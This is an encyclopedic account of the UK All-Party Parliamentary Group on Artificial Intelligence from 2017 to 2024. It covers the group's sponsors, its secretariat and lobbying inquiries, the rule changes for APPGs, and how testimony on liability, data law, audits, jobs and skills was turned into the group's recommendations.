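# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence under Stephen Metcalfe: evidence sessions and findings, 2017 to 2024

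## What the group is and how a session becomes a report

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of members of both Houses of the UK Parliament. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, set it up in January 2017 and co-chaired it until Metcalfe left the Commons in 2024. Several times a year they brought experts to Westminster for an evidence session of about 90 minutes. Big Innovation Centre, the London think tank that serves as the group's secretariat, then published an account of what the experts said, often with recommendations to government.

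### An informal group beside the official committees

Parliament has had hundreds of all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs). mySociety's *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024) mentions groups on jazz and parkrun. Under the rules in force when the AI group began, any MP or peer could join a group, and outsiders could join as non-voting members. A group needed only four officers and two meetings a year. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015) said that groups were not official parliamentary bodies and must not present themselves in ways that might cause confusion with select committees. The cover of every APPG report had to state that neither House had approved the report and name any outside organisation that had compiled or paid for it.

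A select committee is an official committee of one House. The Commons has one for each government department, with up to 11 members, who choose their own inquiries, take written and oral evidence and report to the House. The government then usually has 60 days to reply, according to UK Parliament. This is only a convention. In Hansard's *Point of Order*, the Chair of the Commons tells an MP with an overdue reply that the Chair has no power to compel one. A committee that gets no reply can still complain that ministers have broken the convention, but an APPG can't, because no such convention covers its reports.

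Metcalfe sat on the Commons Science and Technology Committee from 2010 to 2019 and chaired it in 2016-17, when he and Clement-Jones founded the group. Metcalfe recalls in *Driving Science & Technology* that they wanted parliamentarians to pay more attention to the opportunities and risks of AI. The rules allowed a peer such as Clement-Jones to be co-chair, but the registered chair, who was responsible for the group's compliance, had to be an MP.

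Clement-Jones also chaired the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017-18, so its work is easily confused with the APPG's. The Lords appointed this temporary committee for a single inquiry, and it published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018. UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records that two ministers, Sam Gyimah and Margot James, wrote to him about the government's response on 27 June, and that a debate in the Lords was to follow. For some months, he was hearing experts on AI for both bodies. Ministers were expected to answer the Lords committee's recommendations but not the APPG's. Anyone assessing what the APPG achieved has to keep the two sets of recommendations apart, because a government reply to the Lords committee is not a reply to the group.

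### The first session

The group set its themes well in advance. Its programme for the year, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017), lists eight numbered evidence meetings between March and December, on subjects such as "data capitalism", business models and jobs. An advisory board of outsiders met shortly before four of them. In the programme, the group also invited anyone interested in giving evidence to email the secretariat.

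The opening session, "What is AI?", took place in a Commons committee room on the evening of 20 March 2017. Metcalfe chaired it, and 113 people took part, five of whom gave oral evidence. Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, began by distinguishing strong AI, a machine whose intellectual capability is functionally equal to a human's, from weak AI, which automates one specific task. AI's successes at the time, such as face recognition and lip reading, were all weak AI.

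Alex Housley, founder of the start-up Seldon, called AI an umbrella term and explained machine learning, the part then making the most progress. Programmers of ordinary software write rules that turn data into an output. In machine learning, they supply the data and the expected output, and an algorithm uses these to train a model for one task, such as classifying or predicting.

The other three speakers said less about how to define AI. Jon Andrews of the accountancy firm PwC wanted a language for AI that specialists and the public could share. David Ferguson of EDF Energy described work on predicting equipment failure in power stations and on setting customers' heating. Ankur Modi, who ran StatusToday, which analysed workplace behaviour, called AI "the most misunderstood term since the Internet".

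During questions, Clement-Jones asked what it meant to say that the UK was in the lead, and Wooldridge pointed to companies such as DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought. Someone in the audience asked where the speakers would put a billion pounds. They chose finance for economic return and health for social value.

### What the write-up kept

Niki Iliadis, a researcher who served as rapporteur, wrote up the evening as a 35-page theme report, APPG AI's *What is AI?* (2017). It combines a summary of each speech with ten written submissions, five from the speakers and five from other people. The written evidence was more divided than the evening seems to have been. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, defined AI as the attempt to get computers to do the sorts of things that human and animal minds can do, and did not expect human-level general intelligence this century.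 Rodolfo Rosini, head of the start-up Weave.AI, advised the group to ignore the distinction between general and specialised AI, because he expected the separate branches to converge until systems could "solve any task".

The participants instead agreed to concentrate on weak AI. On Wooldridge's evidence, that was a sensible choice in 2017, but it did not last long. By 2023 the group had provisionally scheduled another "What is AI?" session for November 2024, with a question about how ChatGPT had changed the use of technology.

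A report's text can make stronger claims than the submissions it draws on. Andrews wrote that automation could affect around 30% of existing UK jobs by the early 2030s and that the net effect on total employment was unclear. Housley cited an Oxford study that put almost half of jobs at risk within 15 years. Yet the rapporteur wrote that if people learned the new skills, "unemployment related to AI will not be an issue", which is stronger than anything in the speakers' submissions.

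The table of recommendations at the end omits or changes some points from the discussion. Housley's request for easier visas for AI specialists appears in the body of the report but not in the table. The body calls for regulation to prevent large companies from buying up their smaller rivals, while the table's proposal on this is investment in research on industrial structures. The table also omits autonomous weapons, which Wooldridge had listed among the challenges.

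According to the theme report, the group concluded that the opportunities of AI "far outweigh the risks", so long as someone dealt with employment, inequality and privacy. Four of the five speakers worked for companies that sold or used AI, and the rapporteur does not explain how, or whether, the MPs and peers agreed on that conclusion or on the recommendations. The cover text omits the required notice about the two Houses, and the secretariat's name appears only on the next page. It is safer to read the rapporteur's summary as the secretariat's digest of one evening, published in the group's name, though a reader could easily mistake it for a considered verdict by parliamentarians.

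The group ended the year with an annual report, APPG AI (2017), known as *Findings 2017*. In later years the secretariat published a Parliamentary Brief after each session, with an overview and the witnesses' written evidence, and put recordings of the sessions online. The recordings matter because the write-ups remained selective. For example, APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024) includes a notice that it is a "creative transcript" and leaves some points out.

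### Who paid, and what they got

Parliament does not fund the sessions. Companies and universities paid Big Innovation Centre to run the group. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, which reproduces the official register, lists Barclays, Deloitte, PwC, KPMG, the law firm Olswang, BP and Oxford University as the funders from January 2017. The first theme report adds EDF Energy. Three of the five speakers at the first session (Wooldridge, Andrews and Ferguson) came from organisations that supported the group, and a partner at Olswang wrote one of the other submissions. Wooldridge's expertise in AI qualified him to speak regardless of sponsorship, but the overlap means that a funder had a good chance of being heard by the group.

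The list of funders changed over time, and the public record of it is patchy. The register entries that begin in July 2017, 2018 and 2019 name only Big Innovation Centre, while the January 2020 entry names 13 funders, including Microsoft and Oracle. The 2023 entry lists seven, but the group thanks 13 in its own programme for 2023-24. The programme includes BT, Cognizant, Duolingo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which are missing from the register entry, and leaves out PwC, which is in it. The sources do not explain the difference, though some sponsors may have joined after the secretariat filed the entry.

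By then sponsors had seats on APPG AI's "permanent advisory board". In that programme, the group lists 13 supporters and 13 board members, one from each supporter. The board was to meet four times a year to help set the strategy on topics and to comment on the group's output. It included Brunel University and Innovate UK, a public funding agency, but no trade union, consumer body or civil liberties organisation. One of its meetings fell on 11 September 2023, the date set for a session on AI in education, and its members included the head of government affairs at Duolingo, which sells a language-learning app. Nothing shows that Duolingo shaped that session, but its seat gave it an opportunity to do so that a teaching union lacked.

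A later list of the board has 24 names and is somewhat broader, including Meta, Santander and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

openDemocracy and The Guardian found that more than half of the roughly £25 million given to APPGs since 2018 had come from the private sector. The examples in openDemocracy's *Weapons makers and private firms donate £13m to get exclusive access* do not include the AI group. In April 2023 the House of Commons Committee on Standards, in its report *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, called the groups a valuable part of Parliament's work but saw "a significant risk of improper access and influence" by commercial interests and hostile foreign actors.

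Big Innovation Centre responds that it and its groups have "always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines". Its *Driving digital transformation with APPGs* adds that the lobbying registrar has never listed it as a lobbyist. That is true, but the registrar has investigated the think tank twice. After a journalist raised the matter in August 2020, the registrar asked whether it was lobbying for APPGs without registering, and issued two formal notices before the case was settled. The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of Investigation* (2020) accepted the think tank's assurances that it had never contacted a minister on behalf of its AI or blockchain groups, and that its work for them was "restricted to back-office administration". A second inquiry, after a Guardian article about a blockchain group event, ended the same way in October 2023, and the Office's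 *Summary of investigation* (2023) again relied on the think tank's own account.

Both inquiries also applied a narrow test. The law covers a firm that communicates with a minister or a department's top official on behalf of a paying client, but not a firm that charges sponsors for regular access to MPs and peers, or sponsors who speak for themselves. On 26 February 2024 the technology minister, Saqib Bhatti, met the group's officers and advisory board to discuss the government's plans for regulating AI, and no one had to register as a lobbyist for that meeting. The description "back-office administration" is hard to square with the group's own programme, which lists "advocacy and outreach" among the secretariat's duties, or with the fact that the secretariat writes the reports.

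### The "authoritative voice" and the new rules

Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* describes the group in grander terms than the rules do, calling it "the only permanent, authoritative voice" in Parliament on all AI matters. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board* repeats the phrase, though its preceding sentence describes the group as informal.

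"Permanent" is partly justified, because the group kept meeting after the Lords committee finished its inquiry and closed. But an APPG must elect its officers again after every general election or drop off the register. "Only" is wrong, since Metcalfe himself worked on an inquiry into the governance of AI as a member of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The rules were written to prevent groups from being described as "authoritative". The think tank also says that the UK Parliament appointed it as secretariat, but under the rules each group arranges its own secretariat, and the chair is responsible for that arrangement.

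To make responsibility clearer, the Committee on Standards proposed that every APPG have exactly four officers and at least 20 members, and that no MP be an officer of more than six groups. Groups receiving more than £1,500 a year in outside benefits would also have to publish an annual report, and their four officers would share liability for following the additional rules. The government put the changes to the Commons on 19 July 2023 (Hansard, *All-party Parliamentary Groups*, 2023), and they took full effect on 31 March 2024, after a transitional period.

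The AI group had 17 officers in its 2023-24 programme, drawn from the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party, the non-party crossbenchers and the Church of England's bishops. Fifteen people ceased to be registered as officers on 13 December 2023. On 24 January 2024 Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, and Dean Russell, a Conservative, joined as vice-chairs. With Metcalfe and Clement-Jones, they made up the four officers allowed under the new rules, so the Scottish National Party, the crossbenchers and the bishops no longer had an officer. The rules put no limit on the advisory board, so the sponsors kept their seats on it. By October 2024 Allison Gardner had replaced Metcalfe, and APPG AI (2024) listed two co-chairs, two vice-chairs and an "honorary" vice-chair.

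Many groups did not return after the 2024 election. PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024) counted 138 APPGs that October, down from 553 before the election. Sharon Hodgson, a Labour MP, complained that some of the groups the committee had meant to curb survived while smaller ones had "just been wiped out". The AI group, which had a paid secretariat to do the paperwork, survived.

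## 2017: the first year's evidence and the Findings report

After the general opening session in March, the group held six more evidence sessions in 2017, each on a single subject. The key recommendation of its annual report, *Findings 2017*, was that the government appoint a Minister for AI. The witnesses had often disagreed, for instance about who should be liable for a machine's mistakes and whether the country needed new data law. Several of the recommendations take one side of such a dispute without mentioning the disagreement.

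### Decisions and liability

Lord Clement-Jones chaired a session on ethics and automated decisions at the House of Lords on 27 March, attended by 101 people. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, objected to talk of machines making decisions. Sharkey argued that programmers and designers make the decisions, even in systems that learn from data, and that people then delegate them to a machine. Sharkey said society should settle early which decisions to delegate, and that these should never include the use of violent force against humans. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, asked how the UK could compete if other armies used AI and its own did not. Sharkey replied that the problem was global and needed international consensus.

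Dave Raggett of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, said that neural networks are black boxes that can't meaningfully explain their outputs. He thought that was fine for a car braking for a pedestrian, but not for a decision on a mortgage or a disabled person's benefits. Ben Taylor, who ran RainBird, which sold software for automating decisions, wanted clear rules on liability and an "audit trail" for tracing a decision back step by step.

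Participants all accepted that a human or a company had to answer for what a machine did, but they disagreed about who should be liable. Sharkey seemed to favour holding the programmer liable. Steve Valis, another participant, asked who would develop AI at the risk of a manslaughter charge. Iliadis, the rapporteur, wrote in APPG AI's theme report on the session, *Ethics and Legal in AI* (2017), that most people favoured company liability, because too many people contribute to a product for any one of them to be blamed. Clement-Jones wondered whether anyone should be liable during the trial-and-error stage of software. Metcalfe wanted a high-level advisory group to open a discussion of the whole subject.

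### Data and markets

The general election delayed the next session until 26 June. Its subject was "data capitalism", an economy in which data increasingly determine value. The theme report has the same main title as the March report, APPG AI's *Ethics and Legal in AI* (2017), and the subtitle "Data Capitalism".

The six panellists differed over whether existing law was enough. Mark Skilton of Warwick Business School thought it was not. In Skilton's view, AI differed from earlier technology because it could change data and act on it automatically. Skilton thought a charter on the use of data would help, and also wanted encryption and a distinction between the right to see data and the right to use it for a particular purpose. Maria Ioannidou, a competition lawyer at Queen Mary University, pointed out that competition, consumer and data protection law already applied to data and sometimes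 conflicted. Ioannidou wanted to find the gaps in these laws before anyone made "bold pronouncements about a 'Data Charter'".

Clive Gringras, a technology lawyer at CMS, gave four reasons against any new law for AI:

- It would protect only the people whom the newest technology had harmed, and not those who suffered the same harm by older means.
- Companies and claimants would spend their time arguing over whether a product counted as AI.
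- Businesses might avoid innovating in the UK, while British companies went on using systems built abroad.
- There was already a thicket of data law.

Gringras also wanted developers to be free to mine copyright works and databases without paying millions for licences. Stewart Room of PwC agreed that new law might be unnecessary and preferred what he called soft structures, such as public discussion of how to value data.

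Birgitte Andersen, the head of Big Innovation Centre, also proposed a charter. Under her version, people would share their personal data unless they opted out. Users of driverless cars would have to share theirs to go on the roads, much as drivers must hold a licence. The charter would guide ethics boards inside companies and lead to an official AI watchdog. Metcalfe suggested a ranking to show people how much data they give away when they sign up for a service. Robbie Stamp, who ran the consultancy Bioss International, complained afterwards that data had crowded out the other ethical questions, so that "only half the agenda was really covered".

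Metcalfe chaired the session on markets and business models on 10 July. Six of the 105 people there were parliamentarians. According to APPG AI's *Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models* (2017), the investor Mike Lynch said that 90% of companies had no real AI capability and that much of what they sold as AI was "snake oil". Lynch expected the first companies into a market to gain a lasting lead, because their systems would collect more data and learn faster. The NHS held one of the most powerful datasets, and Lynch warned against giving it to medical AI companies that would then overcharge the NHS for the resulting products.

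Husayn Kassai, co-founder of the identity-checking company Onfido, was more worried about restrictions on data and wanted the Data Protection Bill to make clear that companies had a legitimate interest in processing personal data to train their systems. Michael Aikenhead, an adviser on AI in finance, said rules made too early would be counterproductive.

In a written submission, Rachel Free, a patent attorney at CMS, explained that if a start-up lets the public query its model, a competitor could use those queries to copy it. But closing off access would prevent outsiders from testing the model for bias. *Findings 2017* later called for more transparency but did not address this problem.

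### Clement-Jones's own view

That month the secretariat also issued a short paper by Clement-Jones as a "provocation". *Society as a whole is becoming more and more conscious* (Clement-Jones, 2017) is the clearest statement of the co-chair's own position in 2017, as distinct from the group's. It proposed that businesses relying heavily on AI consider setting up ethics advisory boards. These would check that algorithms were free of bias in decisions on, say, credit or insurance, and would decide what AI should not do within the business. Clement-Jones preferred a common framework to the separate approach for each sector that the Royal Society had argued for. The framework would be voluntary, perhaps on the "comply or explain" principle, under which a company may depart from a rule if it gives its reasons.

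The paper went further on liability, where Clement-Jones thought legislation was necessary to establish who was liable when AI caused damage by working incompetently, inadequately or with bias. It left open whether that should be the company or an individual. It also raised the possibility of a universal basic income and the question of how young professionals would gain experience once AI did the routine work. It described public understanding and acceptance of AI as "perhaps the greatest priority of all".

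### Governance

The governance session on 11 September drew 139 people, the highest attendance recorded in the first six theme reports. Clement-Jones chaired it, and eight witnesses spoke. Their statements appear in APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017).

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at Bath, addressed the black-box problem that Raggett had raised in March. She argued that an auditor of AI does not need to know what each weight in a neural network means, just as a financial auditor does not study the neurons in accountants' brains. She wanted the government to enable both routine audits and audits on demand. She also argued that AI products should carry ordinary product liability, because excusing companies for systems they could not predict or maintain would reward bad engineering.

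The Royal Society and the British Academy had recently proposed a body to oversee data governance. Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, thought the case for a body on AI was at least as strong. Because the two subjects overlapped, he suggested a single body for both, with AI in its name and mandate from the start. He wanted it to begin with immediate concerns such as accountability, bias and privacy, and leave superintelligence and machine consciousness for later.

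Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute gave legal evidence on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to apply from May 2018. It would let people contest automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But the right covered only decisions that were *solely* automated, so an organisation could avoid it by involving a person in the process. Wachter cited a German case in which a bank refused a man credit because of an algorithm's score. The judge rejected his challenge because a human had relayed the decision, even though the bank had relied entirely on the score.

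Wachter also said that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, which made a decision hard to contest. In the group's March report, Iliadis had written that the regulation did give people such a right. Wachter proposed returning to an earlier draft by the European Parliament, which covered decisions "solely or predominantly" based on algorithms and made the right to explanation binding.

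Krishna Sood, a lawyer at Microsoft, asked the government to implement the GDPR but did not ask for it to be stronger. Sood put more weight on principles companies would adopt themselves and on the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by large technology companies.

Julian Huppert, a former MP who ran a research forum at Jesus College, Cambridge, described the independent panel he chaired, which DeepMind's health division had set up to review its work. The division had given the panel a budget, wide access and the freedom to publish criticism. This offered more outside scrutiny than a set of principles, but the company had chosen to create the panel and paid for it.

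Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought the pace of AI progress was very hard to predict more than a few years ahead. He wanted research on the safety of advanced systems and international cooperation to prevent a reckless race. Rosini of Weave.AI warned against basing legislation on the limits of current machine learning, and wanted a national strategy that opened up NHS data and pushed the intelligence services to adopt new technology. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, used the example of sex robots to argue that regulators should act on evidence of harm rather than discomfort.

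The published statements hardly support Iliadis's claim that the panel "agreed that the Government should begin regulating now". Huppert warned against regulating too tightly as well as too loosely, and Brundage asked mainly for research and cooperation.

### Jobs and skills

On 16 October Metcalfe and Clement-Jones co-chaired a session on inequality, education, skills and jobs, with eight witnesses and 131 participants. APPG AI's *Inequality, Education, Skills, and Jobs* (2017) records the year's widest disagreement.

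Chace, now a witness, thought it "highly likely" that within 30 years more than half the population would be unable to earn a living. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, Chace argued, machines would be about 8,000 times as powerful in 20 years, and this time they would replace thinking as well as muscle. Chace used horses to show that automation could cause lasting unemployment, although it had not yet done so for people. The American horse population fell from 21.5 million in 1915 to about 2 million. Chace expected self-driving vehicles to start putting a million British drivers out of work between 2021 and 2025, and warned that the resulting panic could bring something worse than fascism. Chace wanted new research institutes to prepare a plan, but rejected a universal basic income, arguing that a society that could offer half its people only subsistence would collapse.

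John Hawksworth, PwC's chief UK economist, stood by the forecast the firm had given the group in March. But he said its figure of 30% of jobs at risk measured only what was technically feasible, and that cost, law and public resistance would slow automation. He also said automation would raise productivity and so create spending that supported other jobs. He was more concerned about how unevenly the risk was spread, with an estimated 46% for workers with GCSEs or less and about 12% for graduates.

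Neither forecast was strong evidence of how many people would be out of work. PwC had not estimated actual job losses, and Chace extrapolated from the power of chips, though he conceded that more power does not translate exactly into smarter machines. Chace's date for the first shock was too early, since no mass layoff of British drivers had begun by 2025. Iliadis still leaned towards Chace in the theme report, writing that the group had "reason to believe" that AI's effect on work would be "genuinely different" from that of past technologies.

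Shamus Rae of KPMG advised the group not to spend long on this argument, because the next 10 to 15 years would be painful either way. Rae also doubted that new technical jobs would make up the loss, estimating about one engineer for every four skilled jobs displaced. Olly Buston, head of the think tank Future Advocacy, said the share of jobs at high risk of being lost ranged from 22% to 39% across parliamentary constituencies and was highest in former industrial areas of the Midlands and the North. Buston hoped local figures would make the problem more real to people, and asked for research into taxes and incomes that would share the gains more fairly.

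There was little dispute about education. Boden, who had sent written evidence to the first session, said that some people would make AI, many would use it and all would have to live with it. She said schools should introduce children to neural networks, databases and probability, and that existing computer science degrees were poor training for advanced machine learning. Peter McOwan of Queen Mary University cited a finding that over 75% of computer science teachers were not specialists, and said the country needed to train and support another 8,000 within five years.

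Laura James of Doteveryone, a think tank on responsible technology, accepted that AI could get great value from publicly held data, but wanted the public to receive that value. She said public bodies lacked the skill to negotiate with technology companies, and pointed to the compliance failures in the Royal Free hospital's agreement with DeepMind. She suggested that public bodies share what they learned from such deals, build up their own expertise, and perhaps centralise the contracts.

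The last session, on 30 October, covered international examples. *Findings 2017* lists a theme report on the session but does not name its speakers or attribute any recommendation to it.

### *Findings 2017*

The annual report, dated 6 December, is a 12-page brochure that names no witnesses and gives each policy area one page. APPG AI counts 15 events: seven evidence sessions, four advisory board meetings, two dinners and two receptions. The total of 1,309 participants is based on RSVPs to each event, so it measures acceptances rather than attendance and counts regular guests several times. The first six theme reports give a combined total of 682 participants. The group, whose own officers included seven Lords, also claims engagement with 45 MPs and seven Lords but does not explain what counted as engagement.

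Its ten publications include the seven theme reports, Clement-Jones's paper and a submission to the Lords committee on AI. That submission, Big Innovation Centre's *Written Evidence Submitted to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2017), drew on the group's first four sessions. Clement-Jones chaired both bodies, so he received some of the same testimony twice.

The key recommendation was a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, with five objectives:

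1. Produce a roadmap for using AI to realise the UK's economic and social potential.
2. Coordinate six new bodies, including an Office for AI, an industry-led AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a new government advisory body.
3. Oversee and champion the use of AI across government and the country.
4. Keep public faith in the technology high.
5. Keep the UK globally competitive in AI.

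The minister's job would mostly be to promote AI. None of the objectives mentions protecting people from harm. The minister would coordinate the CDEI, which the group also wanted to use to audit companies. The report then sets out six policy areas.

| Policy area | What the group called for |
|---|---|
| Data | A National Data Charter; the CDEI as steward of both data and AI; data trusts to build awareness and trust; the public sector as a lead user of AI, with access to private data; regulators to enforce data practices fit for AI; research on the GDPR and UK data law |
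| Infrastructure | 5G and full-fibre broadband for every region; an updated cyber security strategy; a target date for AI-ready infrastructure, "such as 2025 for the basic version" |
| Skills | Creativity, problem-solving and interpersonal skills in the government's Industrial Strategy; AI in the curriculum at every level; data management courses for all ages; diplomas for teachers |
| Innovation and entrepreneurship | Incentives for small firms to adopt AI; public funding for work that combines new technologies; investment in fast-growing firms rich in intellectual property; a campaign on how to present intangible assets to investors |
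| Trade | Case studies of successful business models; a specialised AI trade body; research on tax, especially double taxation |
| Accountability | Organisations to answer for the decisions of algorithms they use; standard records of decisions; audits through the CDEI; company ethics boards; industry partnerships and an international forum on governing AI |

Some of these calls closely follow what a witness said. The skills page repeats Boden's list of neural networks, databases and probability, and McOwan's aim that teachers should teach GCSE computer science "confidently", but omits the figure of 8,000 teachers. The proposal that the CDEI look after both data and AI matches Cave's idea of a single body. The group also wanted to put data trusts in charge of public awareness, which is odd because a data trust is a legal structure in which an independent steward manages data on behalf of others.

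### From testimony to recommendation

In the June statements published by APPG AI, only one of the six panellists, Skilton, asked for a data charter, and Ioannidou advised against rushing into one. Iliadis nevertheless wrote that "most agreed" on a plan to review the law and then build a charter. At that stage, the charter was meant to educate people, set a standard of transparency and guide developers.

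By December the charter had become a tool for releasing data. The group wrote that it "must shift data protection policy" towards one that "opens and releases data". This is much closer to Andersen's version than to Skilton's, which had paired the charter with encryption and limits on use. Andersen made the same case for opening up personal and business data, and for public services as "lead users" of AI, in an undated set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Data Capitalism, and the Tech Giants*. Andersen, who headed the secretariat, therefore seems to have shaped the data page more than any witness did.

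The group listed privacy, consent and the right to explanation as concerns, but its proposals on data mostly favour access. They omit Wachter's two amendments, which would have given people firmer rights, and James's demand that the public share in the value of its data. Sharing by default would also be hard to reconcile with the GDPR where a company relied on consent, because the GDPR requires consent to be an active choice. Several witnesses believed that better safeguards would make people willing to share more, but the group did not make this argument and asked only for more research on the GDPR.

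The call for algorithm audits is easier to trace to the evidence. The call for records showing "the progress from one step to the next" draws on Taylor's "audit trail" in APPG AI's March report. Bryson's evidence in September supports the call for audits, and APPG AI included "monitoring and auditing systems" in that session's action points. But Taylor wanted to trace the reasoning behind each decision, which Raggett had said a neural network could not explain, while Bryson's audits did not require tracing that reasoning. The group presented the two ideas together without saying what an auditor would inspect, or what power an advisory body would have to make a company comply.

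The call to hold organisations accountable repeats a September action point almost word for word, but replaces "companies" with "organisations", which extends it to public bodies. It reflects the majority view in March. Clement-Jones had called for legislation on liability in July, but the group did not, nor did it explain how an injured person would get compensation.

Other recommendations have little or no support in the reports on the second to sixth sessions. No witness in them asks for a Minister for AI or proposes the 2025 date, and the closest match to the infrastructure page is one line from Rae about making the industrial revolution "equal across the country". The tax research and the trade body also have no source in these reports, though they may have come up on 30 October. The trade page's wording about a shift from e-commerce to "AI-commerce" comes from a think piece that the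 secretariat had written for Innovate UK and handed out at the July session. The calls on intangible assets are among the action points in APPG AI's July report, but none of the six speakers made them in evidence. They match another recommendation in Andersen's slides, to back intangible assets with finance.

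## 2018 and 2019: accountability, skills and the government's response

The group's programme for 2018, set out in its brochure for the year, covered the six policy areas of *Findings 2017*: data, skills, accountability and ethics, innovation and entrepreneurship, the future of trade, and infrastructure. The group also promised reports and a "roadmap". No annual findings report for 2018 or 2019 has come to light, so there is no second list of recommendations to compare with the first. The group's views in these two years must be pieced together from press reports, articles by Metcalfe and the witnesses, and two long publications that the secretariat produced with companies.

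### Who answers for an algorithm

The group held its session on accountability on 12 March 2018 and invited a technology journalist to watch. Goodman (2018), in *AI Regulation & Ethics*, reports that the session covered three questions: how to make ethics part of business decisions, how to assign responsibility for algorithms, and which bodies could audit them. The last question followed from the group's call three months earlier for audits through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI).

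Aldous Birchall, who led work on AI in financial services at PwC, one of the group's funders, made the most concrete proposals. He said that holding someone responsible requires a chain of causality, and that ownership brings responsibility. He suggested something like an MOT, the annual roadworthiness test for British cars, for autonomous vehicles. He also wanted to adapt engineering standards to AI, train engineers and organisations to think about risk, and give existing regulators a remit over AI. He argued that each industry needs its own safeguards because AI raises different problems in finance and healthcare. This was close to the sector-by-sector approach that Clement-Jones had rejected in his 2017 paper.

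Sofia Olhede, director of UCL's Centre for Data Science, wanted a more consistent approach across industries. She said most algorithms aim for a good result on average, which may be enough for recommending a purchase but not for a decision that changes someone's life. When organisations collect data automatically, the people who use technology most produce most of the data, so a system trained on it may serve the elderly badly. She asked for standards for selecting and looking after data, and for common principles for company ethics boards, which were starting to "spring up like mushrooms". *Findings 2017* had asked for incentives to set up more of these boards but had said little about how they should work.

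Two of the other witnesses ran firms that advised businesses on such matters. Robbie Stamp of Bioss International, who had complained in 2017 that data was crowding out ethics, said that AI could not be ethical because it had no "skin in the game". He preferred to set boundaries on the work people give to AI rather than hard and fast rules, and recommended his own firm's protocol for doing so. Tracey Groves of Intelligent Ethics wanted companies to measure their ethical conduct as they measure other performance, and wanted people to have legal redress when AI got things wrong. Tom Morrison-Bell of Microsoft warned that AI would fail without public trust, whatever its benefits.

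They also differed on transparency. Birchall said that most companies were becoming more open and did not want black boxes. Olhede said that people had a right to an explanation of a decision about them, but asked what would count as one, since not every algorithm is easy to explain. Groves thought people could trust a technology without knowing exactly how it worked. Nobody in Goodman's account mentions Sandra Wachter's evidence, given six months earlier, that the new EU data law contained no binding right to an explanation. Nor does anyone propose a body with the power to inspect a company's system, unless Birchall meant existing regulators to have it.

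### *Learning to Learn*

The group had held its session on skills two weeks earlier, on 26 February, with five witnesses and an audience of over 100. In October the secretariat published a report on the subject with the accountancy firm KPMG, another of the group's funders. *Learning to Learn* (Iliadis, 2018) starts from the claim that AI will change tasks in every industry, including office work. The forecasts it cites differ widely. One put 35% of existing UK jobs at risk over two decades, while PwC expected AI to displace 7 million jobs over 20 years and create 7.2 million.

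Employers were short of specialists, with the job site Indeed counting 2.3 AI vacancies in Britain for every suitable candidate. But Iliadis argues that people will need three kinds of skill: to build and manage AI, to work with it, and to live with it as citizens. Training more specialists is therefore not enough. Even someone building an AI system has to solve problems and think critically, so the usual contrast between "hard" technical skills and "soft" ones such as creativity is false. The most important skill is the ability to keep learning new ones, because nobody knows which skills will be in demand in 20 years.

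The recommendations to policymakers follow from this:

- Reward creativity and critical thinking as well as science and mathematics.
- Teach the ethics of AI within science and technology courses.
- Bring AI into schools, with fast connections and training for teachers.
- Pay for research into which skills each industry will lack.
- Build learning to learn into formal education and the National Retraining Scheme, a government programme for adults.
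- Improve careers guidance, and run a competition for AI that can assess people's abilities.
- Reward employers that offer lifelong learning.

In 2017 the group was mostly concerned with teaching people about AI. The idea that schools should also teach *with* AI is new here, and the evidence for it is thin. Iliadis cites a Microsoft study in which pupils who received personalised instruction did better than 98% of those taught traditionally, but as Iliadis reports it, the finding is about personalised instruction rather than AI. The central proposal is that schools could teach learning to learn, either in separate courses or within existing subjects, but Iliadis gives no evidence that either approach works.

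KPMG also had a prominent part in the report. Robert Bolton, a KPMG partner, gave evidence in February, then wrote a foreword and several of the report's essays. KPMG had also built a tool to predict which tasks in a company AI would affect, which the report calls "pioneering". Management consultants sell many of the ideas in Bolton's essays, such as redesigning jobs around AI.

Some contributors raised points that do not appear among the recommendations. Kevin Green, formerly head of the recruiters' trade body, wanted the government to turn the Apprenticeship Levy, a charge on large employers, into a broader training levy that would also cover temporary workers. Jonnie Penn, an AI researcher at Cambridge, warned against fitting the education system too closely to the supposed needs of "any hyped emerging technology". Penn said that the British computer industry had recast programming as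 a man's job in the 1950s and 1960s and so lost a generation of expert women.

### Schools, and Metcalfe's case for AI

Sir Anthony Seldon, vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, complained in *Learning to Learn* that neither government nor Parliament understood what AI would do to education. The group held a session on that subject in March 2019. *How artificial intelligence tools can be used to improve education*, an undated post from the innovation foundation Nesta, written by one of the witnesses, appears to describe it. The speakers were Seldon, Rose Luckin of UCL, Joysy John, then Nesta's director of education, and Priya Lakhani, founder of the education software company Century Tech.

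John asked for public funding for classroom AI, especially tools for teachers and for running schools, and for a test-bed where companies could try their products in real schools. John also wanted the government to commit to a system of responsible sharing of education data by 2030, and exam bodies to offer a prize for using AI in assessment. The test-bed was probably the most useful proposal, because it might have produced the evidence that *Learning to Learn* lacked.

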